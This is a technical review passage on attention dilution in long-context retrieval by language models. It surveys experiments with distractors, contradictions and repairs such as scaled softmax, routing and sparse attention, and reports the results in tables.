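Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B by measuring how much attention each of 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences received. The logarithms of these amounts were not normally distributed, and with 100 sentences they were not independent. The largest standardised value was still within 7% of √(2 ln N) in five of the six cases. Gemma answered correctly in all 30 trials and made no mistakes even with 400 filler sentences. The strongest competitor can therefore grow as predicted without causing errors, as long as the target stays far enough ahead.

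### Ten thousand documents in one context

The theory applies most clearly to a model that searches a large collection by attention alone. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built such a model, BlockSearch, from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its context holds up to 10,000 short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a question. The model has to write the code of the document that answers the question. Documents can't attend to one another, and position numbers restart at each document, so a larger collection doesn't produce unfamiliar positions. Training used 256 documents at a time.

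The table shows results for real web search questions from the MS MARCO dataset, where 10,000 documents come to about 950,000 tokens. The model settles on the first digit of the code at layer 19. The fourth column gives the length of the correct document's contribution to that layer's attention output, divided by the length of the whole output. The last column is for a conventional single-vector search model trained from the same base model.

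| Documents | BlockSearch names the right one | At least one head in layer 19 ranks it first | Its share of layer 19's output | Conventional search model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 0.91 | 95.5% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 0.19 | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 0.06 | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.01 | 20.2% |

As the collection grew, the layer's output shrank by only 36%, but its content changed from the right document to the wrong ones. The memory reading's estimate that a 64-entry head could hold 1.2 million items assumed random values, which mostly cancel, but the wrong documents' values did not cancel here. The typical cosine similarity between outputs for different questions also rose from 0.47 to 0.90, as one would expect if the wrong values share a common direction.

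Besides dilution, the collapse also reflects a sharp rise in the number of close competitors. Gollapudi and colleagues built the full collection from 400 correct documents and 24 deliberately similar ones for each question. They made smaller collections by keeping all the correct documents and sampling from the rest. Each question had an average of about 0.25 similar documents in the 500-document collection and all 24 in the 10,000-document collection. The total number of documents therefore rose 20-fold, while the number of close competitors rose almost 100-fold.

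The conventional search model also fell, to 20.2%, even though it has no softmax over documents to dilute. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, stayed within 4 percentage points of that model at all five sizes tested, ending at 16.2%. Gollapudi and colleagues take Gemini's decline as a sign that the collapse is general. It seems at least as likely that these collections get harder to search as they grow, and that dilution explains mainly the gap between BlockSearch and the other two models.

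Measurements inside the model show that the correct document lost attention both because it had more competitors and because its logits fell relative to the rest. In the six layer-19 heads that carry the retrieval signal, its typical share of the attention fell from 82% to 0.2%, a drop of 7.94 in log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)). Twenty times as many equally strong competitors would account for ln 20, or 3.00, of that drop. The other 4.94 came from the relative fall in the correct document's logits, the highest of which fell from 25.3 to 13.9.

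Because documents can't attend to one another, the correct document's keys are almost the same in every collection. Its code also had little effect on its logits, so the query must have changed. A query in layer 19 depends on the attention outputs of earlier layers, which also contain more of the wrong documents as the collection grows. Dilution therefore probably compounds from layer to layer, which neither theorem describes.

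The heads did better than the final answer at every size, but the comparison favours them because only one of the 16 heads had to be correct. With the heads' scores added together, layer 19 ranked the right document first for only 6% of questions at 5,000 documents, fewer than the model answered correctly.

### Filler and contradictions

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, kept the context length fixed and varied the text around a target sentence. The target was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. The rest of the context was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or sentences of the same form about nouns drawn from a list of 51. The five models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

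Neutral filler had little effect on accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96 to 100% up to 32,000 tokens, and three other models did about as well up to 4,000. The fifth model, OLMo 2 1B, fell to 91% at 2,000. With sentences of the same form, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to 11 to 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The damage came from contradictions between sentences, not from their shared form. Liu drew the nouns at random, so some sentences gave a different code for the same noun. At 32,000 tokens, a context contained about 50 of these contradictions. In contexts of up to 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100% without a contradiction and 25 to 52% with at least one. Sentences about other nouns made very little difference at these lengths. Every context of 4,000 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether form alone becomes a problem at those lengths.

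Ghaffari and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 3 4B, using 50 distractor sentences. They replaced some with decoys identical to the target sentence except for the number. The last row of the table shows what a model would score by picking at random among the target and the decoys.

| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
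| Guessing | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The drop in accuracy from the first decoys, which the paper emphasises, is about what guessing would give, considering that there were 15 trials per column. Nothing in the question distinguished the target from a decoy. When the decoys had a different label, such as "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100%.

In both experiments, the worst results therefore come from several entries stored under the same key. A dictionary would return the latest entry, while softmax attention with equal keys would average them all, and neither has a way to identify the one that the experimenter considers correct. A larger margin over other keys would not help. Contradictions are common in real contexts, for instance when a document contains both an old and a new price, and resolving them requires information about dates or sources.

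Ghaffari and colleagues also tested two larger models from 2025 on 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, in which every record had the same form but concerned a different character. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 32 of 36 questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 58 of 60, whereas both made no errors when the other records were unrelated. When other characters shared the right character's surname, Claude answered 32 of 32 correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 59 of 60. The evidence that form alone matters is weak, because the models made very few errors and over a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons.

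### Does attention predict the errors?

Liu also measured attention directly. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the target sentence in a short context, then recorded the average share of their attention, a, that went to that sentence in longer contexts. Across 126,473 trials with up to about 2,000 tokens, ln(1/a) explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the loss on the right answer, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the context length explained 2 to 8%.

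The comparison slightly understates the importance of length, which varied only fourfold. It also depends heavily on the contradictions. In contexts without any, where losses were small, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance. When a model has to choose among contradictory sentences, its attention will tend to match its choice, whatever determined that choice. Liu didn't change the attention to test whether the answer would change too, so the correlation doesn't show that attention determined the answer.

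If the probability of the right answer were proportional to a, each unit of ln(1/a) would add one nat of loss. The measured slopes were steeper, between 1.4 and 4.0. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until a fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply, so the rest of the network can compensate for moderate dilution but not for much more.

Long contexts can also lower accuracy without competition. Du and colleagues attributed the drop to length itself, because accuracy fell even when they hid the filler from attention and kept only its positions. Liu reproduced this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where 30,000 hidden tokens lowered accuracy by 11 to 18 percentage points. But in the retrieval task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by 46 points with 32,000 hidden tokens and didn't fall when the same tokens were visible. Hidden tokens can't take any attention, so the loss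 probably comes from position gaps that were absent from the model's training. On MMLU, visible blank space also lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, from 59% to 36% at 4,096 tokens. The finding that length alone does little harm therefore applies to this retrieval task and these fillers, not to long contexts in general.

### The first hard distractors

Misleading passages that don't contradict the answer are a better test of dilution. In *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026), each question came with one passage containing the answer and enough others to fill up to 128,000 tokens. Some were hard distractors, passages that a keyword search found for the question but that didn't contain the answer. The rest were either repeated filler or random Wikipedia passages.

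The first few hard distractors caused most of the fall in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with filler, raising the share of hard distractors among the other passages from zero to 10% caused 58% of the total fall. If accuracy had declined steadily, that step would have caused only 10% of it. Most other combinations of model, dataset and length showed the same pattern to some degree.

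This follows from the margin rule with two groups of competitors. Gao and colleagues measured the margins in the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the right passage led filler by about 7 to 10 and hard distractors by only 2 to 3. On average the difference was 5.8, so a hard distractor took about 340 times as much weight as filler of the same length. With 1,000 competing passages of equal length and margins of 8 and 2.5, the right passage would get these weights:

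| Hard distractors | Weight of the right passage |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 10% | about 10% |
| All | 1% |

The softmax formula and the measured margins are enough to calculate this curve, without memory or kernel theory. The calculation is rough because Gao and colleagues averaged the logits over all the tokens of a passage, and a single high-scoring token can get much more weight than it would at the passage's average logit. The large margin over filler also fits Liu's finding that filler does little harm.

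The next experiment is harder to explain by dilution. Gao and colleagues started with a context of 131,000 tokens and gradually removed passages until 27,000 were left. In one version, 80% of the distractors were hard at the start, and they removed only hard ones. In the other, 20% were hard, and they removed only random ones. As the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both versions. It rose more in the first version only at the end, when almost no hard distractors remained.

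If hard distractors took most of the attention, removing only random passages should have helped very little, because the hard ones remained. Random Wikipedia passages may compete more strongly than repeated filler, which would explain part of the gain. Or shorter contexts may help for reasons unrelated to competition. In a further test with 20, 50 or 80% hard distractors, accuracy rose as the context shrank but hardly depended on the percentage, even though the margin rule predicts much less attention to the right passage at 80% than at 20%. So the margins explain the steep start well, but not what happens after that.

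### Repairs as experiments

Changing the attention itself gives stronger evidence than measuring it. If dilution causes the errors, restoring the target's weight should remove some of them.

One repair is scalable softmax, which Ken Nakanishi proposed in 2025. It multiplies every logit by s ln N, where s is a learned number. If the target leads each of N competitors by Δ before this scaling, the sum of their exponentials relative to the target's is N exp(−sΔ ln N), so

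weight of the target ≈ 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

The target's weight doesn't fall as the number of competitors grows, provided sΔ is at least 1. At sΔ = 1.5, it rises from 97% with 1,000 competitors to 99% with 10,000, but at sΔ = 0.8 it falls from 20% to 14%. If a competitor scores higher than the target, scaling lowers the target's weight.

Gollapudi and colleagues trained a version of BlockSearch with this scaling. They also tried adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which works much like an attention sink. A third repair, routing, needed no retraining. It ranked the documents by their logits in layer 16 and let the later layers attend only to the 256 highest-ranked. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each version named a correct document in the largest collections. HotpotQA questions each require two documents.

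| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| With a learned constant | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| With logits scaled by ln N | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| With routing to 256 documents | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Conventional search model | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

The learned constant hardly helped, which isn't surprising, because it can shrink a head's output but leaves the ratio of attention between the right document and the wrong ones unchanged. On MS MARCO, scaling raised the right document's typical share of attention in the retrieval heads only from 0.2% to 1.9%, but that was enough to close most of the gap to the conventional model.

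Routing is the best evidence for dilution in these experiments. It kept the strongest competitors and removed thousands of weaker ones, and the unchanged model then did almost as well as the conventional one. Much of the harm must have come from documents that a head would never rank first. However, routing left 256 documents, the same number used in training, so the later layers were back in conditions they had been trained on, which could explain part of the recovery.

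Sharpening a finished model's attention is less successful. When Gao and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 1 to 0.9, which increases every margin by 11%, accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. Veličković and colleagues tried a temperature that depends on how spread out each head's weights are. In their single-head model, it raised accuracy with 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. Adding it to a trained Gemma 2B didn't work, but when they also used it during fine-tuning, the model did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. Changing the temperature affects every head, including those that need to average widely, so its failure without retraining is weak evidence against the dilution account.

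Sparse weights are another possible repair, and in theory a more complete one. With 1.5-entmax, one of the sparse functions described earlier, a target that leads every competitor by 2 gets all the weight, however many competitors there are. Its lead over the average competitor then needs to grow only like σ√(2 ln N), just enough to stay ahead of the strongest one. This removes the extra requirement that comes from the sum in softmax's denominator.

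Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, using language models with 420 million parameters trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the models' accuracy at finding a single fact in a longer text.

| Attention | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 94.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Softmax with logits scaled by log n | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
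| Sparse weights | 99.8% | 89.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Sparse weights with learned scaling | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Sparse weights alone were hardly better than softmax at the longest lengths, and scaling alone helped far more. With sparse weights, a target whose score falls too far below its competitors' gets zero weight. In a copying task at 16 times the training length, sparse weights alone got 0.2% of sequences right, compared with 99.4% for softmax. The learned scaling lets each head sharpen or flatten its weights as the text grows, and different heads learned quite different schedules. On a harder version of the fact-finding task, the best model scored only 25% at 8,192 tokens.

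The kernel reading gives a separate reason for such scaling. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the label of a table row from labelled rows in its context, a task much closer to ordinary regression than language modelling is. In one test, the model had to recognise points near a single labelled example while the number of examples elsewhere grew to 15,000. Accuracy collapsed without scaling but stayed at 100% with a scaling factor that depends on both ln n and the query.

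In kernel-smoothing terms, the distant examples outweighed the near one because the bandwidth was too wide for so much data. According to smoothing theory, the bandwidth should shrink as the number of examples n grows, but as a power of n rather than logarithmically. The scaling factor here is a flexible learned function of ln n, so its success isn't evidence for either rule. The factor also improved predictions on ordinary tables with at most 2,048 training rows, so its benefits are not limited to extreme dilution.

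### Errors after the right item has been found

A model can also attend to the right item but give the wrong answer. In the test with 300 records, GPT-4.1 made three errors across all conditions, and each time it cited the correct record. These citations suggest that the mistakes came after the search, though they don't prove where the model's heads were attending.

BlockSearch can fail while writing its answer, because it produces the four-digit code one digit at a time. Standard training always supplies the correct earlier digits, but in use the model relies on its own, which may be wrong. Gollapudi and colleagues added training on the model's own digits. With 5,000 documents, this raised the share of correct answers from 15.0% to 18.8% on MS MARCO and from 6.2% to 13.0% on HotpotQA. The extra training was meant to fix how the model writes the code, but it could also have improved the attention.

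A larger margin would not prevent these errors. An experimenter could distinguish them from errors caused by dilution by directly raising the right item's attention weight and counting how many wrong answers remain.
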